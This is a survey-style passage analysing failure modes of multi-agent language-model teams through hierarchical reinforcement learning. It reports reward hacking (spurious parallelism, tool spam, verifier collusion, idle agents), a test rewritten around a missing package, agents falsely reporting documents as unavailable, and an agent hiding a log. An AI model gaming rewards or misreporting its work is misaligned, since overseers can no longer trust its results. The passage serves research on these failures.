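One failure of finished systems looks like non-stationarity. In the "evolving enterprise" scenarios of Shekkizhar and colleagues, new specialists join a team while it is answering requests for data. Their arrival often disrupted the routing, so that requests that used to reach the right specialist no longer did.

The scenarios draw on *EvoHarnessBench* (2026), a benchmark that keeps the tasks the same and adds tools, skills and agents only between stages. It includes 520 tools and 62 specialist agents, and at each stage the agent sees everything added so far, including items irrelevant to its task.

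In HRL terms, adding specialists changes the set of options, which Sutton and colleagues' theorem requires to be fixed. But the old specialists still do exactly what they did before, so an HRL manager's records for them would still be correct, and it would only need to learn about the new ones. It might try a new option too often at first, then adjust based on the results. The orchestrator has no such records. It reads a directory, which is now longer, and Shekkizhar and colleagues found that an agent's decision to contact another depends heavily on the wording of the task, how the others describe themselves and how many there are.

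A simple experiment, removing the newcomers, would separate the two causes. The frozen orchestrator should return to its old routes at once, but an HRL manager whose workers had changed would keep making mistakes, because shortening the list would not restore the old workers. Until somebody runs that experiment, disrupted routing is best classed as the *same outcome from another cause*, and the obvious remedy is to filter the directory. It is unclear how common the problem is, since Shekkizhar and colleagues give no rate for it. They add that overall scores in these scenarios can't separate poor routing from endless rounds of questions.

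### One option takes over

An HRL agent can end up using only one of its options. Suppose a manager has two workers, A and B, that could learn the job equally well. A happens to succeed first, so the manager values it slightly more. If the manager picks the worker it values more nine times in ten and picks at random otherwise, A gets about 950 of the next 1,000 subtasks and B gets about 50. The extra practice makes A much better, which justifies the manager's preference, and A eventually learns the whole task while B learns very little.

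As with options that shrink to a single step, the task's reward doesn't correct this.

An orchestrator in training can fall into a similar loop, known as serial collapse, in which it stops delegating and does everything itself. A language model can already do many tasks alone, but delegating well takes further skills, such as writing complete instructions and merging the answers. Say that the orchestrator succeeds on 60% of tasks alone and on 50% when it delegates, but would reach 75% with practice at delegating. If training rewards only success, the orchestrator delegates less often and never gets the practice that would make delegating the better choice. The subagents are frozen, so the loop holds back only the orchestrator's skill in using them.

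Moonshot built its reward around this problem. Zhang sets out the formula from the company's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026):

r = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish.

- r_perf is the result of the task.
- r_parallel pays the orchestrator for speeding up the work by running it in parallel, which counters serial collapse.
- r_finish pays it when the subagents it started finish their work. This counters spurious parallelism, in which an orchestrator starts subagents that do nothing useful in order to collect r_parallel.

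The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training. In the example above, a bonus worth 0.2 raises the return on delegating from 0.50 to 0.70, which beats 0.60 for working alone, so the orchestrator delegates and gets practice. Once delegating succeeds 75% of the time, it beats working alone without the bonus. A permanent bonus would do harm on easy tasks. If the orchestrator succeeds 90% of the time alone and 80% with a team, the bonus would raise the return on delegating to 0.80 + 0.20 = 1.00, and training would teach the needless delegation that Ding and colleagues measured in finished models. The finishing term must also fall to zero, because an orchestrator could collect it by handing out trivial jobs that always finish.

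Once the bonuses have faded and only r_perf remains, a slow solo run that gets the right answer earns the same reward as a fast parallel one, unless a limit on time or steps makes slow runs fail. Without such a limit, the orchestrator could drift back towards working alone.

According to the Kimi announcement, the resulting system can use up to 100 subagents, make up to 1,500 tool calls and run up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how much each term of the reward contributed. Zhang regards Moonshot's system as the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator, but points out that the company hasn't published its schedule for lowering the weights, or enough detail for outsiders to repeat the training.

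ParaManager is a four-billion-parameter orchestrator that can send up to four requests at once to subagents and tools in each round. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned it on 4,470 successful runs before training it with reinforcement learning. When they skipped the fine-tuning, the average number of turns per task dropped until the model was answering directly in a single turn. They explain that without fine-tuning, the model rarely writes a valid request, so most runs that use subagents end in an error and earn little reward, while a direct answer avoids such errors.

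The reward in those experiments also included a parallelism bonus for runs that averaged at least 1.25 requests per round. If Yuan and colleagues used the same reward without the first stage, the bonus was evidently not enough to prevent the collapse. A bonus encourages a model to try a behavior, but the model must be able to do it passably before practice can improve it.

Fine-tuning alone gave an average score of 63.4% on eight benchmarks, and reinforcement learning raised it to 70.5%. A version that could make only one request at a time reached 66.5%. Yuan and colleagues report that the trained orchestrator split its calls almost evenly among the three models (34.2%, 33.1% and 32.6%), which they interpret as a sign that it exploits their different strengths. Choosing models at random would produce a similar split, so a breakdown by type of subtask is needed to support that interpretation.

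Serial collapse in agent teams corresponds to one option taking over in HRL. Both can be described as a manager's choice among options, and the same loop drives both. The remedies are also similar. HRL designers, too, train workers before the manager needs them or reward varied choices, as Henaff and colleagues did with their entropy bonus.

### Subagents with nothing useful to do

Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ThreadWeaver*, looked for signs of spurious parallelism. Their system is a single model that splits its reasoning into threads, works on them at the same time and joins the results. The threads aren't separate agents with their own tools, but the temptation is the same, because the reward includes a bonus for parallel work. A correct answer earns 1 plus

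min(0.5 × η, 0.2), where η = 1 − L_longest / L_total.

L_total is the number of tokens (pieces of words) the model writes, and L_longest is the number on the longest path through that text, which determines how long the user waits. If the model writes 10,000 tokens and the longest path is 7,000, then η is 0.3 and the bonus is 0.15. The model could cheat by adding threads of useless text. If it padded the total to 14,000 tokens without lengthening the longest path, η would rise to 0.5 and the bonus to its ceiling of 0.2, but the user would wait just as long.

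Lian and colleagues saw no clear evidence of such cheating. They credit the fine-tuning on well-divided solutions before the reinforcement learning, a limit of 40,000 tokens per run, and the small size of the bonus, which is given only when the answer is correct.

However, one of Lian and colleagues' own comparisons suggests that the danger is real. GRPO normally subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward, then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the group's rewards differ. Lian and colleagues left out the division. Suppose eight runs are all correct, half with a bonus of 0.10 and half with 0.12. The differences from the average are only 0.01, but so is the standard deviation, so dividing turns them into +1 and −1. This makes the difference in bonus as strong a signal as the difference between right and wrong answers in a group with half of each.

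When Lian and colleagues put the division back, accuracy on one set of competition problems fell from 79.9% to 74.8%. The total text grew from 21,100 to 30,100 tokens, and the longest path from 16,900 to 18,700. On these averages, η rose from about 0.20 to 0.38, so the model's bonus for parallel work nearly doubled even though it was slower and less accurate. This is the pattern one would expect from spurious parallelism, although Lian and colleagues present it as a stability problem and nobody has shown that the extra threads were redundant.

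Counting subagents is a poor way to measure the benefit of parallel work. *SwarmBench* (2026) compares models as orchestrators by how many subagents they run at once and how much time this saves. Kimi K2.5 ran the most at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. Some of Kimi's subagents may have been useless, or it may have divided the work unevenly. If one of ten subagents takes an hour and the other nine take five minutes each, the run takes an hour, only 45 minutes less than doing the same tasks one after another.

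Spurious parallelism may have a counterpart in HRL. With one of the penalties that Ammoura and colleagues tried, the agent prioritized keeping its options running over doing the task. Their own scheme resembles Moonshot's in that the extra term vanishes when it is no longer justified.

Zhang lists five ways in which teams in training exploit a reward.

| Failure | What the reward pays for | What the agents learn to do |
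|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-parallelism (spurious parallelism) | Running work in parallel | Start subagents that do nothing useful |
| Free-riding | The team's result | Leave the work to others |
| Communication padding | A score for each message | Write longer messages |
| Tool spam | Each successful tool call | Make calls that nobody needs |
| Verifier collusion | Approval by a model judge | Drift along with the judge |

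Padding and tool spam can occur with a single agent. Any reinforcement learner that earns reward for each call will tend to make more calls, and the usual fix is to reward a call only if the task succeeds. Free-riding, however, requires at least two agents that share a reward.

### Agents that idle

Suppose one robot searches the rooms and another is supposed to check the cupboards, and both earn a reward of 1 when the parcel reaches the door. The first robot finds the parcel without help in 75% of runs, and the second collects the same reward in those runs while standing still. Training makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever it did before a success, so the second robot becomes more likely to stand still. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning call such a robot a lazy agent.

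*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025; not the Zhang who wrote the survey) reports lazy agents in ReMA, an earlier language-model team for mathematics. In ReMA, a planning agent sets goals and monitors progress while a reasoning agent does the calculations. The two agents take turns and share the same weights but have different prompts. Only the final answer earns a reward, which the training method applies equally to every turn.

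To measure each agent's contribution, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's access to one turn and recorded how much its predictions for the next turn changed. Before training, both agents contributed. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell towards zero, while the planning agent became dominant. The reasoning agent often left its turn blank or summarised what the planner had just written. After 150 training steps, ReMA's reward collapsed to zero.

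On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the team scored 75.0% before training and 74.4% after. A difference of three problems is too small to show that training did harm, so the averages over seven benchmarks are more useful.

| System | 7-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, trained | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Team, untrained | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| Team, trained as ReMA | 52.0 | 57.2 |
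| Team, trained with the new method | 58.4 | 62.5 |

Ordinary training improved the team by about two points, but the team still did worse than a single trained agent. With the new method, Dr. MAMR, the team did better than the single agent by three to four points.

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the training formula, which divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns in the run. If a two-turn run and a six-turn run both reach the right answer, each turn counts for 1/2 in the short run and 1/6 in the long one, so training reinforces each turn in the short run three times as strongly. Runs with blank or copied replies tend to be short, so the formula favors them.

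This explanation covers only half of the cases. When both runs fail, the same division should discourage the short run three times as strongly, which would work against lazy behaviour. Zhang and colleagues state that the short run gets the milder penalty, but their formula implies the opposite. The bias can favour idling only if lazy runs succeed often enough. Their experiments are consistent with the division being only part of the cause. Removing it helped but didn't cure the problem, so they also added a reward for turns that influence what comes next and let the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. On four benchmarks, the full method scored 1.6 to 7.5 points above a version that kept the division, and 1.8 to 10 points above a version without the reward for influence.

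Sharing one reward causes problems even when no agent is idle. Dr. MAS, a different training method despite the similar name, deals with agents that take part in only some of the runs. Suppose a team attempts a problem eight times and succeeds four times, and that it calls in a checking agent only when the draft looks doubtful. The checker takes part in four runs, one of which succeeds. Ordinary GRPO compares every run with the team's average of 0.5, so the checker gets one score of +1 and three of −1, an average of −0.5. Training therefore discourages most of what the checker did, even though it failed more often because it was working on the worst drafts. According to Zhang's survey, Dr. MAS normalises the scores for each agent separately. The checker's own average is 0.25, so its success now scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. These scores add up to zero, and training can compare the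 checker's good work with its bad work. The survey reports that GRPO becomes unstable in teams without this correction.

Both problems have counterparts only in multi-agent reinforcement learning. ReMA's planner and reasoner look like a manager and a worker, but they learn as two agents with one shared reward. Dayan and Hinton's rule of reward hiding prevents idling by design, because a worker that ignores its order earns nothing even if the overall task succeeds. In hierarchical reinforcement learning with options, the manager would also learn to stop choosing a lazy option, whereas ReMA's reasoning agent gets its turn whatever it does.

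Feudal rewards might therefore fix the problem of lazy agents, although they don't fix the same problem in HRL. A developer would reward the reasoning agent for completing the step the planner had set, and withhold the team's reward. Judging whether the agent had completed the step would be difficult, though, because a step in a mathematical argument has no measure like the distance between HIRO's worker and its subgoal.

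### The value of not delegating

The orchestrator's own decisions raise a further problem of credit. To learn when to delegate, it needs to know

E[R | history, delegate] − E[R | history, don't delegate],

the difference in expected reward between the two choices after the same history. A run shows only one side of it. If the orchestrator starts three subagents, no record exists of what would have happened if it had carried on alone.

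A single run doesn't show what would have happened if the manager had chosen differently. An HRL manager in the four rooms can find out because it returns to the same doorway thousands of times and tries each option there. An orchestrator's history is a long text that will probably never occur again word for word, and comparing different runs instead can give the wrong answer. If an orchestrator succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks, which it handles alone, and 50% of the hard tasks, which it delegates, delegation looks harmful. But if it would have solved only 30% of the hard tasks alone, delegation raised its success rate on them by 20 percentage points.

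Zhang concludes that this difference can't be determined from ordinary runs without covering both choices in training or making further assumptions. GRPO's repeated runs of the same task help with the first decision because they all start from the same text, but their histories diverge after that.

Liu and colleagues get around this by comparing what follows from different decisions made at the same point in a task. Their orchestrator works in stages, proposing an intermediate objective, planning the subtasks for it, handing them out and then deciding what comes next. During training, the software picks a decision in a finished run, keeps everything before it, has the orchestrator decide again and reruns the rest of the task. The repeated decision is the choice of either an objective or a plan, so the method doesn't directly compare delegating with working alone, but the same procedure could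 do so.

Each decision is replayed only a few times, so luck strongly affects the results, and Liu and colleagues adjust for it. They score a decision that succeeds in k of n replays by the probability that its true success rate is higher than that of a decision that fails in all n. If all success rates are assumed equally likely at first, one success in one replay scores 0.83, and four in four scores 0.996. The trained orchestrator beat the best alternative by 0.7 to 3.8 points across seven benchmarks, though this reflects its planning method as well as its credit assignment.

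Any learner that never tries an action lacks evidence about it, so the missing comparison isn't specific to HRL or multi-agent reinforcement learning. The new difficulty for language-model teams is that situations almost never repeat, so a team has to repeat them on purpose. Longer runs also make it harder to tell a single tool call's contribution from chance, because one success or failure may be the only feedback on 1,500 calls.

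### The silent lead

The first two failure modes described by Shekkizhar and colleagues look like serial collapse in agents that have finished training. A "silent lead" submits the work without contacting an agent that holds material it needs. In "wording-driven discovery", an agent contacts another only if it is told in the task what the other one holds.

A lead agent running in Codex had to prepare a letter about fees. It noticed that several documents were missing, decided to base its draft on the ones it had, and recorded the gap in its memorandum. It could have asked three other agents, and one of them, the communications analyst, had the missing commitment letter. In another scenario, a Claude lead reviewing an employee handbook reasoned that it had no reason to send the listed agents privileged work because they hadn't asked for the memorandum. In 46 runs, a Codex lead sent no messages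 and never mentioned the other agents.

The wording of the task affected whether leads asked for documents. They tended to ask when the assignment named the specialists' files and not to ask when it didn't. In one exception, the assignment mentioned eight attached documents, but the Codex lead found only four. It asked the communications analyst for the others, even though the assignment didn't say who had them.

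In HRL terms, serial collapse is a manager repeatedly choosing to act alone when another option would serve better, but the cause appears to differ from that in HRL. If training had taught these models that delegation doesn't pay, they should avoid it however the task is worded, yet naming a file is enough to make them delegate again. Ding and colleagues also found that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models Shekkizhar and colleagues ran in Codex, delegated far too often. A settled preference for working alone is unlikely to produce both results.

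But training can still be the cause of a failure that a change in the prompt reduces. In the experiments on lazy agents, training certainly caused the idleness, yet a prompt that discouraged trivial replies raised the team's MATH500 score from 74.4% to 75.6% and restored some of the idle agent's influence. A model could also have learned to delegate only when the prompt names the helpers, if its training tasks always named them. Comparing the same model before and after orchestration training would test whether training is the cause, but Zhang notes that Anthropic and OpenAI haven't disclosed whether they train coordination with reinforcement learning at all.

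For now, the silent lead is best classed as the *same outcome from another cause*. Moonshot's bonus for parallel work can't help an agent whose weights are frozen. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest changing the model, the software around it or the protocol. For example, the software could show each lead agent a list of the documents the others hold.

An orchestrator trained on the scores from these scenarios would have little reason to start asking the other agents for information. The lead can write much of the scored document from its own files, so even a silent lead scored 0.74 out of 1 in the fee-letter case and 0.87 in the handbook case. Shekkizhar and colleagues recommend testing collaboration with criteria that the lead can't meet alone. A training reward would need such criteria too, to prevent serial collapse.

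## Information lost between agents

The standard options framework assumes that the manager sees the full state at each decision, whereas an orchestrator depends mostly on its subagents' reports. If a manager can't tell two states apart, its estimate of an option's value, Q(s, o), averages over both, and the option with the highest average may be the wrong choice in one of them.

### One report for two situations

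Suppose a subagent finds the parcel and reports only that it is in the north-east room, whether it is on the floor or in a locked cupboard. Each is equally likely. The orchestrator should send a robot at once if the parcel is on the floor, but should get the key from the caretaker first if it is in the cupboard. The courier leaves in ten minutes, so there is time for only one plan, and the orchestrator can't tell from the report which one is right.

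If the orchestrator responds to that sentence by sending the robot with probability p and getting the key otherwise, its chance of success is

½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½,

whatever the value of p. A stronger model with the same sentence would do no better. An HRL manager with the full state would know about the cupboard and could learn to choose correctly every time.

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves a general version of this. A decision rule that is always right exists if and only if, for every observation, all the situations that could produce it share at least one correct action. If every robot carried a key, for example, sending a robot at once would work in both situations, and the vague report would do no harm. When k situations look identical and each needs a different action, no rule can guarantee success more often than one time in k. With three such situations, a yes-or-no hint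 raises that limit from a third to a half, and a second hint removes it. Heng credits the underlying idea to older work, including reinforcement learning research on perceptual aliasing.

If a planner, a critic and a panel of voters all start from the same sentence, they can't recover a missing fact through discussion unless they can derive it from that sentence. In the parcel example, however, the subagent had seen the cupboard, so a better message or a single question would have prevented the failure. If no agent had looked, one would have had to go back to the room.

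### Supplying the missing fact

Heng tested the theorem on 40 pairs of tasks. Each task is based on a log of 60 events in which three teams save, undo and restore changes to a shared setting, and the model has to name the setting's current version. One task in each pair shows the whole log, and the other hides the last event, which could be any of three operations, each leading to a different version. GPT-6 Sol solved all 40 tasks with the complete log. The table shows its results with the last event hidden.

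| Set-up | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Low, medium or high reasoning effort | 12, 17 and 14 of 40 |
| A planner and a verifier | 13 of 40 |
| Majority vote over five attempts | 13 of 39 |
| A tool that can't show the hidden event | 13 of 40 |
| A tool that can read any event | 40 of 40 |
| One sentence naming the current version | 40 of 40 |

Heng designed the tasks so that the models could do no better than guess, which made low scores inevitable, so the models' behaviour is more informative. GPT-6 Sol's stated confidence fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45, so it seems to have recognised that it was guessing. In 76 of 80 similar tasks in a companion study, Claude Haiku 5.5 named the version from before the hidden event, as if the event had changed nothing. That answer was always wrong. An orchestrator with the same habit would take a gap in a report to mean that nothing had gone wrong.

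Information can also go out of date. In a simulation of customer service at a phone company, Heng changed a figure on the account after the agent had read it but before the agent acted on it. The agent used the old figure in all ten runs, even when software checked its actions against company policy. The error disappeared when software compared the version the agent had read with the current one. An option-based manager doesn't have this problem when it chooses an option, because it observes the state again at that point.

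A team can fail even when every agent has the relevant information. Heng gave teams of three agents a shared limit of 20 commands. Ordinary teams exceeded it in all five runs, and teams that could see the running total still exceeded it in four of five. Teams stayed within the limit when software refused the 21st command or gave each role its own quota. The overruns happened because the agents shared one limit and none of them controlled the total.

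Sharing everything would also fill the context window, so a developer needs to know which facts a report must contain. Finding the smallest sufficient set is computationally intractable in general, but Heng describes a simple procedure that finds a workable one. Software searches for two situations that produce the same report but allow different actions, adds the field that tells them apart using the fewest resources, and repeats until no such pair remains. For the parcel, it would add a field for whether the robot can reach it without a key. In 200 simulated purchasing projects whose rules changed over time, this procedure made no avoidable errors and used 28% of the resources needed to share every field. Keeping the original fields under the new rules blocked 2,618 valid actions, nearly a quarter of the total. The simulation involved no language models, and the procedure needs a list of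 possible situations, so it can't find a distinction the developer never thought of.

### Options joined by an artifact

*Learning to Hand Off* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the idea of options but drops the assumption that any agent sees the full state. In its model, one agent works at a time and then passes on an artifact, such as a draft or a program. The next agent sees only some function of that artifact and its own private notes. Each agent's turn is an option that lasts a varying number of steps and ends at the handoff. No manager sits above the options, so the agent that has just finished chooses its successor based on its own partial view.

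This breaks the usual update rule. To learn from an option, the manager needs the value of the best choice in the state where the option ended, but here the agent that has finished can't see what its successor sees. Li and colleagues have the successor work out this value, b, from its own view and send it back. The first agent then moves its estimate towards

y = R + γ^τ b,

where R is the reward earned during its turn and τ is the number of steps the turn took. Suppose a planner works for three steps, earns nothing and hands its plan to a coder, who judges that the best way to continue is worth 0.8. With γ at 0.9, the planner's target is 0.9³ × 0.8, or about 0.58. The planner learns how useful its handoff was without seeing any of the coder's notes.

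Li and colleagues prove a limit on the error in these estimates when only the choice of successor is learned and the agents themselves stay frozen. The limit has three parts. One comes from the neural network's inability to represent the values exactly, and another shrinks as the agents gain experience. The third comes from what an agent fails to see in the artifact, and more experience doesn't reduce it. Its size depends on

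(ε + γ̄Lδ) / (1 − γ̄).

Here ε is the largest error in predicting a turn's reward from the partial view, δ is the corresponding error in predicting what happens next, L measures how much δ affects the values, and γ̄ is the largest average discount over one turn. If ε is 0.02, δ is zero and γ̄ is 0.9, the result is 0.2, so the error per handoff can grow tenfold over a long chain of handoffs.

However, the proof compares each agent with one that reads the whole artifact, so its formula counts only information lost in reading. If the artifact's author left out the locked cupboard, that agent misses it too, and the formula doesn't count the loss. This is a serious limitation for teams whose subagents write their own reports.

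In a simulation with ten agents, Li and colleagues gradually hid more of the artifact. The loss in performance had a correlation of about 0.92 with the estimated gap. They also trained four GPT-4o-mini agents to pass mathematics problems to one another. The rule for choosing the next agent used only four yes-or-no facts: whether an answer existed, and whether an agent had modified it, checked it and judged it correct. The learned routes matched the best of the hand-designed workflows on three sets of problems. Four facts can therefore be enough for choosing the next agent, but the agents still had the conversation itself when they worked on the problem.

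One of the hand-designed workflows gives more direct evidence of information loss. Its editor agent, which wrote the final answer, received feedback only through another agent. This workflow scored 0.8 to 2.9 percentage points lower than the other workflow that combined the same methods.

### Forgotten and restarted conversations

Information can also disappear within one agent. Cemri and colleagues describe a HyperAgent run in which an agent tried to test a fix for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The test needed another package, lightgbm, which wasn't installed, so the agent rewrote the test to use a scikit-learn model instead. Later it told the planner that lightgbm was still missing and that this was the remaining problem, as if it had never written the replacement. MAST labels this as loss of conversation history.

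The choice of model greatly affects how often lost history and conversation resets occur. In 100 ChatDev runs with CodeLlama, 46 showed lost history and 50 showed a reset. With Qwen on the same tasks, one run showed lost history and two showed a reset.

Starting again isn't always harmful. In *Humanize MLE Agents*, by Li and colleagues (a different group), agents that alternated, with deliberate resets, wrote responses late in a run that averaged 86% of their early length, compared with 61% for agents that worked alone. The shared files survive these resets, so mainly discussion is lost. A reset does harm when the discarded text contains the only record of something that matters later, such as the replaced test.

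Heng gives an exact rule for what an agent can safely forget. Two histories can share one memory if every continuation is valid after both or after neither. Suppose an agent has 20 commands to spend and must complete three steps before it finishes. Its memory needs to record only the number of commands left, which steps it has done, and whether the run has ended or broken a rule. That makes 21 × 2³ + 2 = 170 possible memories, however long the transcript is.

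An HRL manager that sees the full state does not need to remember earlier events. Lost history and harmful resets in language-model teams therefore resemble the problems of single reinforcement-learning agents that see only part of the state and need memory to make up for it. The remedy for both is a record of every fact that could change a later decision.

### Facts that stay with one agent

In AppWorld, a supervisor holds the user's account details and a specialist agent operates each app. Cemri and colleagues describe a run in which the phone agent knew the required username format but didn't tell the supervisor. The supervisor didn't ask, so the logins kept failing and the task failed. The specialists had instructions to ask the supervisor whenever something was unclear, but in this case the supervisor was the one missing information.

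A narrow role can have the same effect. In a HyperAgent run on a bug in a plotting library, the agent that searches the code also worked out a possible fix. It sent the planner only the code it had found, so the planner had to work out a fix again. Annotators labelled this as information withholding. In another run, the same kind of agent did the same thing, but the label was reasoning–action mismatch, so MAST's figure of 0.85% for withholding is probably too low.

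An orchestrator can also fail to pass on information it receives. In a sales scenario, Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded a coordinator that asked a legal specialist about a discount and received an approval with two conditions, a 12-month limit on price protection and a 7% cap on increases at renewal. The coordinator never passed these on to the agent that kept the customer records, so the final record lacked them. Here the coordinator failed to relay an answer, whereas a dropped price ceiling is a change to an instruction on its way down.

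Sometimes an agent receives correct information but doesn't use it. In one example from Cemri and colleagues, a painter has 12 rooms to paint at seven hours each and has finished five of them. An agent answered that 14 hours of work remained. It then reviewed another agent's solution, agreed that the correct figure was 49 hours, and still gave 14 as its final answer. A better report wouldn't have helped, because the agent already had the correct answer in its context window. Agents can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a correct answer because others disagree.

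### Documents described as missing

Shekkizhar and colleagues use the term "confident false missing" for a deliverable that describes a document as unavailable when another agent has it but was never asked. In one run of their market-share scenario, the lead agent contacted none of its three colleagues. Its memorandum listed an expert report and a sales spreadsheet under the heading "not reviewed because not provided", but the technical specialist had the report and the financial analyst had the spreadsheet. In a sales scenario, a coordinator wrote that four colleagues "did not issue records", although there was one it had never messaged.

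This does more damage than silence alone, because the person who reads the memorandum will think the team looked for the document and may stop looking too. The lead had evidence only that the file wasn't in its own folder. It treated its own view as the full state, which an ordinary option-based manager can reasonably do, but this assumption is false when an agent's colleagues have private files.

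Lead agents also misjudge what information other agents have. In a "misdirected request", an agent asks another to analyse material that only the requester holds. One lead summarised a privileged memo that a specialist had never seen and asked the specialist to compare legal options. The specialist answered from the one document it did have and warned that it couldn't see the memo. Other agents answered from assumptions in the request without such a warning, so their replies looked better informed than they were. If an agent briefly states what it has and hasn't read, the lead can see where the gaps are.

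Finally, two agents can each file a record that makes sense on its own but contradicts the other's. In a simulated security incident, the commander blamed a fault in a content delivery network, while the forensics agent reported a stolen access credential. The commander had withheld the one log entry that would have resolved the disagreement. In a successful negotiation, by contrast, the buyer's agent sent the seller's agent the exact terms it was about to file and asked it to point out any differences first.

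Comparing records two at a time may miss conflicts. Heng had agents match terms across several vocabularies, for example deciding that "author" in one meant the same as "writer" in another. An agent that saw all the vocabularies produced no hidden conflicts in 40 tasks. When each agent saw only one pair, the combined result had them in nine of the 40. Each match looked fine, but a chain of them made two different terms in the same vocabulary equivalent. Checking each pair separately found none of these conflicts, but checking the whole set found all nine. The agents then removed more matches than necessary, and average accuracy fell slightly, from 0.796 to 0.774 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

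### Where the counterparts lie

State abstraction is the closest match within HRL to a fixed report format that omits a relevant fact. A designer hides parts of the state from a policy so that it has fewer cases to learn. This works as long as the hidden details don't affect the right choice. Dayan and Hinton's warning about a manager's coarse view concerned cases where they do affect it. A report form with no field for locked cupboards fails for the same reason, and adding the missing distinction fixes both problems. Heng's tasks with hidden events show that supplying this distinction is enough for a language model.

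Most subagent reports have no fixed format, so the subagent chooses what to include each time and may mention a detail in one report but omit it from another. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the worker doesn't make this choice because the designer has already decided what the manager sees.

Feudal information hiding is a deliberate design choice, though it resembles these failures. Dayan and Hinton's manager still finds out whether the worker carried out the order, without relying on the worker's report. Information hiding makes it possible for agents in language-model teams to withhold information, but it isn't itself a counterpart of that withholding.

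Multi-agent reinforcement learning deals with agents that see different parts of a situation and must decide what to tell each other. In one common model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, the agents act at the same time and share a reward. Li and colleagues point out that this model doesn't quite fit a pipeline in which one agent works at a time. But it allows for failures that HRL leaves out, in which an agent has a relevant fact and doesn't send it, or receives one and doesn't use it. Cemri and colleagues cite methods from this field for learning when to communicate and which messages to attend to, but don't test them on language-model teams.

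Withheld information, ignored input, misdirected requests and documents wrongly described as missing can therefore be matched, tentatively, only to failures in multi-agent reinforcement learning. The same is probably true of inconsistent records between agents that share the goal of keeping them consistent, because the agents must coordinate two separate choices. The security commander is harder to classify because it had private orders to conceal the cause, so a better channel between the agents might not have changed what it sent.

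### Asking for clarification

An HRL worker can't ask its manager what a subgoal means. The nearest thing in reinforcement learning is an action that an agent takes to gain information. In the parcel example, acting on the vague report succeeds half the time, so it is worth 0.5 if success is worth 1. If asking the subagent lowers the reward by 0.1 and always reveals the truth, asking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the orchestrator should ask. An agent trained under partial observation can learn to do this from rewards. Heng adds that a question helps only if the answer separates situations that need different actions, which is why one tool in the hidden-event tasks was useless and another solved every task.

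Failure to ask therefore has a counterpart elsewhere in reinforcement learning, although a frozen agent can't learn from experience when asking is worthwhile. GPT-6 Sol did use the tool that could reveal the hidden event, but in that experiment it was obvious that information was missing, and the tool was readily available. The lead agents in the legal scenarios also noticed that files were missing, but many didn't connect them with the colleagues in their directory.

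Encouraging agents to ask for missing details may not help much. ChatDev has a built-in procedure that prompts an agent to seek more details before it answers. In the runs that Cemri and colleagues labelled, failure to ask appeared in 1 of 100 ChatDev runs with Qwen and 16 with CodeLlama, compared with 4 MetaGPT runs with Qwen and 15 with CodeLlama. These counts show no sign of a large benefit, though other differences between the two designs could hide a small one.

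An agent can't judge when to ask for information or share it without some idea of what the other agents know. Cemri and colleagues suspect that many failures between agents happen because the agents are bad at working this out. They point out that such failures occur even when all the agents share one framework and communicate in ordinary language, so a standard message format is unlikely to prevent them.

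Ishfaq and Melo provide more modest evidence, based on the 39 clear cases described earlier. Of the other 203 traces, they judged 146 unsuitable for a question about what a partner knew and 21 ambiguous, and in 36 the other party had no identifiable knowledge or role to track. In MetaGPT runs, they found clear cases in 28 of 53 traces with GPT-4o, but in only four of 47 with Claude and none of 86 with CodeLlama. Many CodeLlama traces consisted of repeated prompts and loops, which made it impossible to tell what an agent had failed to consider. The low figures for Claude and CodeLlama don't mean that these models understood their partners better.

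Even some of the clear cases have another explanation. In one, a programming agent put a time such as 09:30 into a field that accepts only a whole hour, and the testing agent didn't check the format before trying the schedule. Ishfaq and Melo treat this as a failure to consider the programmer's false belief about the format. But the testing agent could have caught the error by reading the manual, without considering the programmer's beliefs at all.

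Ishfaq and Melo also review earlier studies, based on games and constructed tests, in which models answered more than 80% of questions about how a shared environment worked but fewer than 40% of those about what a partner knew. Other work in their review found that models could state a partner's beliefs correctly and still fail to act on them, so an agent's answers to questions about a partner's knowledge may not predict how well it works with that partner.

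When the levels of an HRL system share one state, they don't have to judge what to tell each other. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, researchers have trained agents to model their partners before choosing an action. Ishfaq and Melo tried something similar by training a small language model on their 39 cases. The training settings were so weak that the weights barely changed, and the model gave the same answers to the 28 test questions as before. Their scoring also relied on shared wording, so an answer could score well by repeating the right phrases without identifying what the partner knew. The experiment therefore can't show whether training on real failures would make agents better at judging what their partners need to be told.

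## Results that nobody checks properly

A subagent's report can contain everything the orchestrator needs and still be false. If a subagent reports that the parcel is at the front door, the orchestrator can send another robot to check or trust the report. MAST's two verification failure modes, one for missing or incomplete checks and one for checks that miss the error, make up 17.3% of its labels. An HRL manager in the standard setting never has to decide whether to check a report, which suggests that weak verification is a new failure in language-model teams.

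### Why a worker's word doesn't matter in HRL

The argument has five steps:

1. In the standard setting, each subgoal comes with a function that takes the state of the environment and returns success or failure.
2. The software applies this function to the state itself, so a worker can change the answer only by changing the state.
3. The manager therefore never has to decide whether to believe a worker.
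4. An orchestrator does have to decide this, because it receives the subagent's own account of the result and usually has no such function.
5. Missing and incorrect verification are mistakes in that decision, and no part of an HRL agent corresponds to it.

The HRL systems described so far support the first two steps. A hallway option ends when the robot is outside the room, and the software behind *SCOPE* counts the items in the player's inventory. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) applies the same principle to a robot that plans with a language model. The planner predicts the state each step should produce, and the robot moves on only if the result matches.

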